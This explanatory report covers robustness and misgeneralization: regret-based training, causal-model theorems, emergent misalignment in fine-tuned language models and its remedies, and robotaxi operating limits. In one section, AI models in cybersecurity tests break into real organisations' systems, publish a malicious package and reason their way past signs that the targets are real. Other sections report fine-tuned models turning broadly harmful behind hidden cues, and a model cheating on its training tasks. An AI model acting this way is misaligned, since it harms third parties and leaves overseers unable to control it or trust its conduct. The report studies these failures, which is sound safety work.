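Minimax regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them. A mouse that ignores the cheese can have a regret near 1 whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

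This provably works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average in any mixture of levels it meets later.

Regret also avoids a problem with the worst-case error used earlier. In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores zero. The worst score is then zero for good and bad policies alike. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so the adversary has no reason to choose it.

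The team compared training methods in three grid games. Ordinary training on random levels misgeneralized until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. Every regret-based method worked at 1% in the maze with cheese in the corner. The most advanced one worked in all three games at every nonzero share the team tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

That last result depended on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, which developers won't have for most real tasks. When the method instead estimated the best score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests. The agent had rarely done well in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there.

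With this approach, a developer doesn't have to guess that the mouse will run to the corner. But someone still has to build a set of levels in which the cheese can be elsewhere, and specify a reward that is correct in those levels. When no training level separated the goals, the method worked only if the adversary could edit existing levels to create ones that did. The 2023 replication describes an alternative in which the agent keeps learning in levels with moved coins, without any reward information. It reports that this agent learned the right goal, but the developers needed access to the new environment beforehand.

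Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that making only an agent's capabilities more robust could worsen outcomes.

### Why broad robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

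They start from a regret bound under interventions. Let $U$ be the agent's score, which they call utility, and let $\Sigma$ be a set of interventions. Someone tells the agent which intervention $\sigma$ has taken place, and it must respond with a policy $\pi_\sigma$ without practising first. The agent meets the bound if its expected score is always within $\delta$ of the best possible:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma$$

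Here $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after the intervention $\sigma$. The set $\Sigma$ contains interventions such as fixing a variable or shifting its value. It also contains random mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability $q$ and another otherwise. The mixtures make it possible to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a tank is full, without seeing it. With probability $q$, someone forces the tank's supply valve shut. Otherwise, they fill the tank by hand. If the tank is empty 80% of the time when the valve is shut, guessing "empty" earns $0.8q$ on average and guessing "full" earns $1 - 0.8q$. These are equal at $q = 0.625$, so an optimal agent switches from "full" to "empty" as $q$ rises past that value. An observer who didn't know the 80% could vary $q$, find where the agent's guess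 changes, and recover the probability as $1/(2 \times 0.625) = 0.8$.

The observer can then force the valve open with probability $q$ and empty the tank by hand otherwise. If the agent now switches when $q$ is about 0.714, the observer can infer that the tank is full 70% of the time when the valve is open. It was full only 20% of the time with the valve shut, so the valve affects the tank.

The agent could not have made these guesses from correlations alone. Suppose a lamp lights up when the tank is full. In ordinary data, the lit lamp and the open valve both go with a full tank, but forcing the lamp on doesn't fill the tank. To guess well when either the lamp or the valve is forced, an agent has to treat them differently. Richens and Everitt repeat this reasoning variable by variable, working backwards from the score through its causes, until they have the whole graph and its probabilities.

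An observer can recover only a less exact model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's expected score can fall short by 0.05, it may switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66 in the first experiment, so the observer learns only that the 80% figure lies between 76% and 84%. For small $\delta$, the error in the model grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit the weakest causal links.

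The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its score. A guess doesn't fill a tank, but a jump in CoinRun changes where the character is, so the 2024 theorem does not cover that game.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. If one action were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
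- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that influences the score, including variables it can't observe.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect their environment. The theorem is compatible with the results on the 16 prediction tasks, where models did best with every available feature and no causal graph. It applies to agents that can withstand every possible change to every relevant variable, while the models in those tasks had to withstand only one particular change of population.

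Here, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The agent might not store anything like a graph or consult one when it acts.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Unlike the 2024 theorem, which is about changes in the environment under a fixed goal, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and changes the goal. The paper proves that any agent that is good enough at reaching a series of subgoals people give it, in order, must have learned to predict what its actions lead to.

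Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. Its first action reveals which one has the better chance of success, and from many such choices an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent handles up to $n$ subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

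$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 0.24 for 11 subgoals and 0.07 for 101. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have learned the environment quite accurately, even if it fails fairly often. The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough model of the environment from such an agent's choices.

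In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The proof assumes the agent can see the full state of its environment. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to partly hidden environments that can be reset.

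Adapting to a new goal requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment. To plan in a fixed environment, an agent needs to predict that an action will open a valve and fill a tank. If both happen in the same time step, the agent doesn't need to know which causes the other unless someone interferes with one of them.

### Knowledge that serves any goal

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse that matters for controlling such agents. A causal model is enough to find good policies for any score that depends on the same variables. An agent that earned a point for every wrong guess about the tank would need the same probabilities and would change its guess at the same values of $q$, but in the opposite direction.

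The theorem therefore applies to whatever the agent is good at, whether or not its developers intended it. If an agent reliably gets to the end of a level under almost any change to the pits and enemies, it must know how these work, and the same knowledge would help it reach the coin. Robustness measured by the intended score would rule out the wrong goal only if some of the changes separate that goal from the intended one. In CoinRun, moving every enemy and pit would not have separated them as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

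Broad robustness is difficult to control because an agent that copes with nearly every change in its environment must know how the environment works. A decision maker could require robustness to fewer changes. The agent would then need less causal knowledge, though it might acquire more anyway. In either case, the decision maker would need separate evidence about what the agent uses its knowledge for.

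Good behaviour in training provides only part of that evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's choices in a new environment can be unpredictable even if we know its goal and it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old one. In the paper's example, a medical system that chooses between two treatments encounters patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two causal models fit all observations of the system but imply opposite treatment choices for these patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system could believe that the second treatment is better by up to 0.8 or worse by up to 0.4. In CoinRun, the agent's goal was uncertain as well.

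Richens and colleagues hope people will be able to extract models of the world from capable agents and use those models to check whether the agents' plans are safe. This could be very useful when an agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. But the method takes the agent's goals as given, so it would show what the agent can foresee but not what it is trying to do.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

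In 2026, language models accidentally applied skills from simulated exercises to real systems. In July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and judged the models' behaviour more harshly.

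In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no one intervened.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it realised this was wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6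 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed separate copies the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take them as evidence of a real system.

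Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

In these incidents, unlike in CoinRun, the models still pursued the goal they had been given, but a limit on how to pursue it failed to carry over. The testers had relied on an isolated network to keep the attacks harmless, and when the isolation failed, the models' skills worked just as well on real systems. The false statement about internet access gave the models some reason to believe they were in a simulation, so the people who set up the tests are partly at fault. But that belief can't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real.

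Anthropic's earlier tests did not include an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, but the company has since built one. In this replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The researchers found no single cause in the training, though adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems.

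## Fine-tuned language models: choosing which trained habits spread

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a skill or a style. The CoinRun agent kept its skills in new levels but pursued the wrong goal. A fine-tuned language model can pick up an unwanted trait along with a skill and carry both into conversations unrelated to the training examples. Its developers then want the skill, but not the trait, to be robust to a change of subject. This is the closest case so far to the harder half of Besserve and colleagues' proposal, choosing which robustness *not* to enforce.

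### Insecure code and answers about everything else

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The team called this emergent misalignment.

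The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

Betley's team also trained two control models. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data explicitly requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. So the flawed code can't explain the effect by itself, and the apparent reason for writing it must matter.

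Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* when they trained models on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, so a developer who skims the data might miss the problem.

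### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the examples change what kind of speaker the model imitates. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum over personas $p$, the kinds of speaker whose answers the model can produce:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

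Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious persona produces 0.1% of a model's answers and half of those are harmful, while the other personas never give harmful answers. Then 0.05% of all answers are harmful. A malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to hide flaws in code, so training on such code raises the malicious persona's share. If that share rises to 40% for every prompt, 20% of answers are harmful on any subject. In the educational examples, a teacher could have written the same code, so training on them need not raise the malicious share.

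Measurements inside the models support this. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. Nadaf found a set of such directions in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning, and adding them caused up to 45% of its answers to be misaligned. At least in these models, fine-tuning seems to strengthen something that was already there.

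### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a simple remedy. Developers fine-tune the model as usual, but with an instruction in the training examples to show the unwanted trait. They remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

The first test used school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them in the ordinary way carried both habits into general conversation. When each training example was preceded by "You always speak in Spanish.", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

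A toy model shows why this could work. Let the probability of a Spanish answer be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a + bc$$

where $a$ is the general habit, $c$ is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if it isn't, and $b$ is how strongly the model responds to the instruction. Suppose that $a = -5$ and $b = 8$ before training. The model then answers in Spanish 0.7% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. To make Spanish 95% likely without the instruction, training has to raise $a$ to 3, and the model then speaks Spanish everywhere. With the instruction, Spanish is already 95% likely. Each training step on a Spanish answer changes $a$ in proportion to $1 - p$, so there is little pressure to change the general habit.

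Tan and colleagues' results fit this account. In training on insecure code, an instruction that described hidden errors reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against speaking Spanish, though this was less effective for a character who wrote in capitals.

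A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets in the standard tests. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude models. Its researchers reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks.

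### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and co-authors introduced in 2025, works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, its activations, and a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. The developers first search for candidate directions with a statistical tool and decide which ones represent the unwanted concept. They then fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations. For perpendicular directions $u_j$ of length 1, an activation $h$ becomes

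$$h' = h - \sum_j (u_j \cdot h)\,u_j$$

The same removal applies when the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate corrections, so training can't reduce the error by making the model use the concept more. It must fit the examples another way.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model that learned to write insecure code. Writing insecure code stands in for a skill the developers want to keep. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote flawed code on 39.9% of test tasks.

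| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Flawed code on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions of greatest variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into simpler features. Both versions of concept ablation reduced misalignment but also somewhat weakened the skill. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the skill suffered because the model may need the concept for legitimate purposes, and that developers should therefore keep the model from forming the new association between concept and task without deleting the concept.

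Their method, GRASP, does this by fine-tuning twice. The first run finds the strongest direction of change in each part of the network. They discard that run, start again, and subtract these directions from every update. Developers don't have to name the unwanted trait in advance, but the method relies on the trait producing one strong, consistent change while the skill produces many smaller ones. GRASP could remove a skill simple enough to produce the strongest change itself, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the directions before subtracting them.

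In another test, they fine-tuned a small model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. The quality of the model's financial advice, on a five-point scale, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

A more drastic removal can eliminate the trained skill along with the unwanted trait. Nadaf removed the persona directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made almost no difference. But without the persona directions, the model also didn't give the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Giving reckless advice may be part of having a reckless persona. If so, no method could keep the advice and remove the persona.

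Blocking a direction may also work only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM*, a 2026 paper on penalising chosen internal features, finds that misalignment can return with prolonged training. Similarly, when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled answers to choose the direction to block, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two.

### Misalignment behind a cue

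In the formula with personas, the malicious share can differ from prompt to prompt. A remedy might therefore reduce it for the questions in a standard test and leave it high elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found this after several common interventions, and call the result conditional misalignment. They added cues from the training data to otherwise ordinary questions:

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
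|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chats | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | "fishing trip" in place of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |

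The last row covers only one question, and the second shows that a lot of ordinary training left only a small effect. The first row is more worrying, because a developer who diluted the bad data and ran the usual questions would have concluded that the model was fine. The third row also qualifies the original finding about educational code, although GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models that had learned insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when the prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. In another experiment, models learned from 90 examples to answer personal questions as Hitler would, with the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, most of the models rarely or never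 said their name was Hitler, but with the original instruction they nearly always did. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. With a differently worded inoculation, far fewer prompts triggered the persona.

The toy model can explain why the original instruction triggers the trait, but not why the opposite instruction does too. Presumably training also ties the trait to other features that all the examples share, such as the form of the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. In two language models, prompts brought a trait back more strongly if they put the model into an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity of internal state predicted this effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, though the evidence is only correlational.

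Dubiński and colleagues still think these interventions can be worthwhile, since they often remove misalignment when cues are absent and reduce it when cues are present. Inoculation may also be safer in Anthropic's training because the model learns from its own answers and the training includes written reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself under the instruction, the exact instruction later triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. But these were small experiments with supervised examples, and Anthropic used reinforcement learning.

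### Clean examples, adapters and words nobody can type

If every training example contains the instruction, the model never sees the skill without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. On average across six setups, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with standard inoculation. This resembles moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, because a few examples separate two things that otherwise always occur together. Mistakenly including examples with the unwanted trait in this set increased that trait considerably, while leaving out examples that belonged there did little harm.

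In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait and can come from unrelated conversations. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the real data with both attached. Since the first adapter already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

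This should help when no instruction can produce the trait. If $b$ starts at 0 in the toy model, training with the instruction raises $a$ and $b$ equally until the model shows the trait 95% of the time, at $a = -1$ and $b = 4$. Without the instruction, it still shows the trait 27% of the time. Riché and colleagues tested such a case by fine-tuning a model on French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model couldn't use the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning it. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French.

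Removing the adapter also removes the cue that training relied on, and users can't restore that cue through a prompt. In three setups where inoculation prompting created surprising triggers, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers with the basic adapter. An automated search in two of those setups also found none, which they call weak evidence. But the basic adapter kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Versions that let the model reduce the adapter's strength kept more of the trait but also had more triggers. Averaged over nine setups, the adapters offered better trade-offs than the alternatives, including concept ablation, but the uncertainty is large.

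A later comparison was less favourable to the adapter. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three models on reckless sports advice that also included historical background, the wanted trait. The adapter made the inoculation instruction a weaker trigger in two of the models, but it erased the historical background.

Africa and Holmes use an invented word as the instruction. They teach the model what the word means, fine-tune the model under that instruction, and remove the word from the vocabulary before release. On the sports data, the English instruction made a Qwen model misaligned in 32% of answers after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and in 0.1% after this one. The model still has the trait, which returns if someone with access to the weights puts the word back. Africa and Holmes see a possible use for this in reserving dangerous skills for trusted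 users. The method failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' wrong answers, which the models often did without any cue.

Gradient routing confines what the model learns from flagged examples to separate weights, then deletes those weights. This comes closer to removing the trait, but on the sports data a Gemma model kept the historical background in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% for the invented word. A developer choosing between the two has to decide whether a hidden trait or a lost skill is worse.

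### What a causal graph would add

None of these methods requires a causal graph. Most still require someone to specify the unwanted trait through an instruction, a set of examples or a choice of internal directions, much as developers of reward models specify the features that must not affect a score. But they can handle traits like malice, which could not be recorded as a variable in a hospital database.

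Assumptions about how the model connects skill, trait and context take the place of the graph. Inoculation prompting assumes that the model already connects the instruction with the trait, and that the skill won't become tied to the instruction too. Concept ablation assumes that the trait has its own directions, which the skill doesn't need. The adapter method assumes that malice learned from general conversations is the same as the malice in the sports advice, and that the skill doesn't come to depend on the adapter. Developers can test these assumptions, but the results may differ for another model or dataset.

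Gilligan-Lee and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the intention of whoever compiled the data causes both the task and the persona in the examples. In this graph, the educational control is an intervention that changes the intention and keeps the code. But the graph describes where the data came from and not which prompts will later bring out the persona, so it can't serve as an invariance specification. The researchers also prove that GRASP removes nearly all of the unwanted contribution when the dataset is large and the task complex. That guarantee applies to the corrections made during training, under assumptions about their structure, and doesn't limit how the finished model behaves.

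GRASP's score of 0.0% comes from a sample of 100 answers to each of eight questions. Even if all 800 answers were independent, a model with a true misalignment rate of 0.37% would give no misaligned answers in about one such test out of 20. More answers to the same questions would make lower rates detectable, but they wouldn't measure how the model responds to a prompt that asks for a Python string.

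Developers who know their training data could at least list the subjects, formats and instructions in it and test each one as a cue. That list would have included fish and Python strings, but probably not an instruction never to adopt an unexpected persona.

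## Robotaxis and military drones: what robustness adds to autonomy, and who is affected

Makers of driverless taxis also list in advance the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which regulators allow a car to drive itself. These conditions are called the car's operational design domain. Nobody needs to sit behind the wheel within the domain, but the car has to stop or hand control to a person when conditions fall outside it. A firefighter or a mayor could read the list and object to an entry.

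### Limits for a map and limits for a camera

California has some of the most detailed rules. Under *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, the manufacturer makes the initial choice of domain. It names the conditions it designed its cars for and lists those they can't handle reliably, such as bad weather or certain types of road. It certifies that it designed the cars so that they can't drive themselves outside the domain. It also describes how a car reacts if conditions change during a trip, such as by handing over to a remote driver or by moving out of traffic and coming to a controlled stop.

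According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service. It must apply for approval again to widen the domain later, whether by adding areas or types of road, changing the hours, removing a listed restriction, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV can also shrink the domain, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

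This is the closest any regulator in these cases comes to being the decision maker Besserve and colleagues hoped for, one who says which robustness to leave out. But the permit only restricts where a car may drive, and the car's software may still be able to drive elsewhere.

Some of the limits are also much easier to enforce than others. A map and a clock are enough to keep a car out of a district or off the road at night. But to stay out of flood water, a car has to recognise it, and flood water may be rare in its training data. So the system that detects when the car is leaving its permitted domain has to be robust too. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that robots need ways to detect unfamiliar conditions and respond before those conditions cause a failure. Image classifiers, they point out, are often confident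 and wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so a low confidence score is not a dependable warning.

### Fifteen cities, no freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars in 15 US cities. It expands in steps, from closed courses to limited testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo reported in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snow.

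In California, Waymo needs approval from two regulators to expand its robotaxi service. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved a wider taxi service in August 2026. Waymo then opened the new areas gradually, with one expansion in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

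Two weeks later, the domain shrank to exclude freeways. Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones in May 2026, and in June the company recalled thousands of cars. (A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a new restriction.) But the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo stopped its freeway trips in every other market as well.

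The earlier permit relied on cars to notice when part of an approved road was closed. Cars still failed to do so after a recall meant to fix the problem, so the DMV replaced a limit that depended on the car's perception with one that can be enforced using a map. The new limit is more reliable, but it also rules out every trip on an open freeway, much as dropping a variable from a hospital model discards its reliable information along with the unreliable.

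Flooding led to a similar change. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes how, in mid-November, several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic, and Waymo paused the service. Five days later, with another storm in the forecast, the company paused its Bay Area service before the rain arrived. A forecast is only a rough guide to when conditions will fall outside the system's domain, but using one doesn't require a car to judge how deep the water is.

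### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company calculated this figure itself, so its methods matter. In an earlier study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, counted nine liability claims for property damage over 25.3 million miles, compared with 78 expected from human drivers, and two for injuries, compared with 26.

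Waymo took part in both studies, but people outside the company file the insurance claims. The two methods also give results in the same direction, and the difference is very large.

Some of the 85% reduction could come from the choice of domain, because a company that pauses for storms avoids some of the most dangerous driving, while people still have to get home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storms account for 5% of human driving and double the crash rate. People's average crash rate would then be 1.05 times their rate in good weather, so avoiding storms would explain a reduction of only about 5%. The comparison still holds only for the conditions in which Waymo drives, and Waymo has driven too few miles for it to reveal much about deaths. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average human driving would have led to about one death over the 100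 million miles Waymo had driven by December 2025.

Crash rates can also miss a specific failure. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. In December, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles. Nobody had been injured, so injury counts would have missed these cases, even though protecting children who step out from behind a bus is one of the main reasons for the law.

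### Why one robustness score misleads

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested this kind of problem in a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They described each environment by five factors: city or countryside, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained small driving systems in some conditions, then changed one, two or three factors at a time. A drive counted as a success if the system completed 200 steps, about seven seconds at the simulator's frame rate, without a collision, leaving the road or another event that ended the drive early.

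Their best system used image features from BLIP-2, a large model that other researchers had trained on pictures and text. It learned to drive only on dry country roads on summer days, with cars. Its average success rate in new conditions was 88.5%, which sounds quite good. The separate results are more informative:

| Test conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same as training | 100% |
| Countryside in winter, with snow | 99.1% |
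| Countryside at night | 92.1% |
| City at night | 84.8% |
| City in the rain | 80.7% |
| City on a dry day | 60.6% |

A system that scored 88.5% therefore failed on about two in five city drives in fine weather. Any single score is a weighted average, and the tester chooses the weights. If 90% of the test drives were on snowy country roads and 10% were in the city in fine weather, this system would score 95%. With the shares reversed, it would score 64%.

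The city results also show that the effects of separate changes can't just be added together. Averaged over the systems, moving from countryside to city lowered success by 31%, and so did moving from day to night, but both changes together lowered it by only 29%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges a system needs. In contrast, moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success by 81%. A regulator who approved night driving and a new season separately could therefore miss the worst combination.

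The choice of score even affected which training data looked best. Of two systems trained on the same amount of data, one from dry summer days and one from snowy winter days, the summer system had the higher average, 52% against 51%. But with one factor changed, the winter system succeeded 98% of the time and the summer system 65%. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because one change from winter leads to different test conditions than one change from summer.)

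These simple systems steered by camera in short simulated drives, so the figures don't apply to a robotaxi with laser sensors and detailed maps. The most robust one also took 2.4 seconds to make each decision, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 30 metres. But the point about averages applies to any vehicle, and it supports California's approach of approving road types, areas and hours separately.

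Training in more conditions helped. When the BLIP-2 system also learned from country roads at night, its success rate in the city on dry days rose to 70%. Companies now generate data for conditions too rare to record. In February 2026, Waymo presented a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces artificial camera and laser data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. As with the altered faces, an artificial flood is useful only if it resembles a real one in the ways that matter for driving, and someone has to think of simulating a flood in the first place.

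### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

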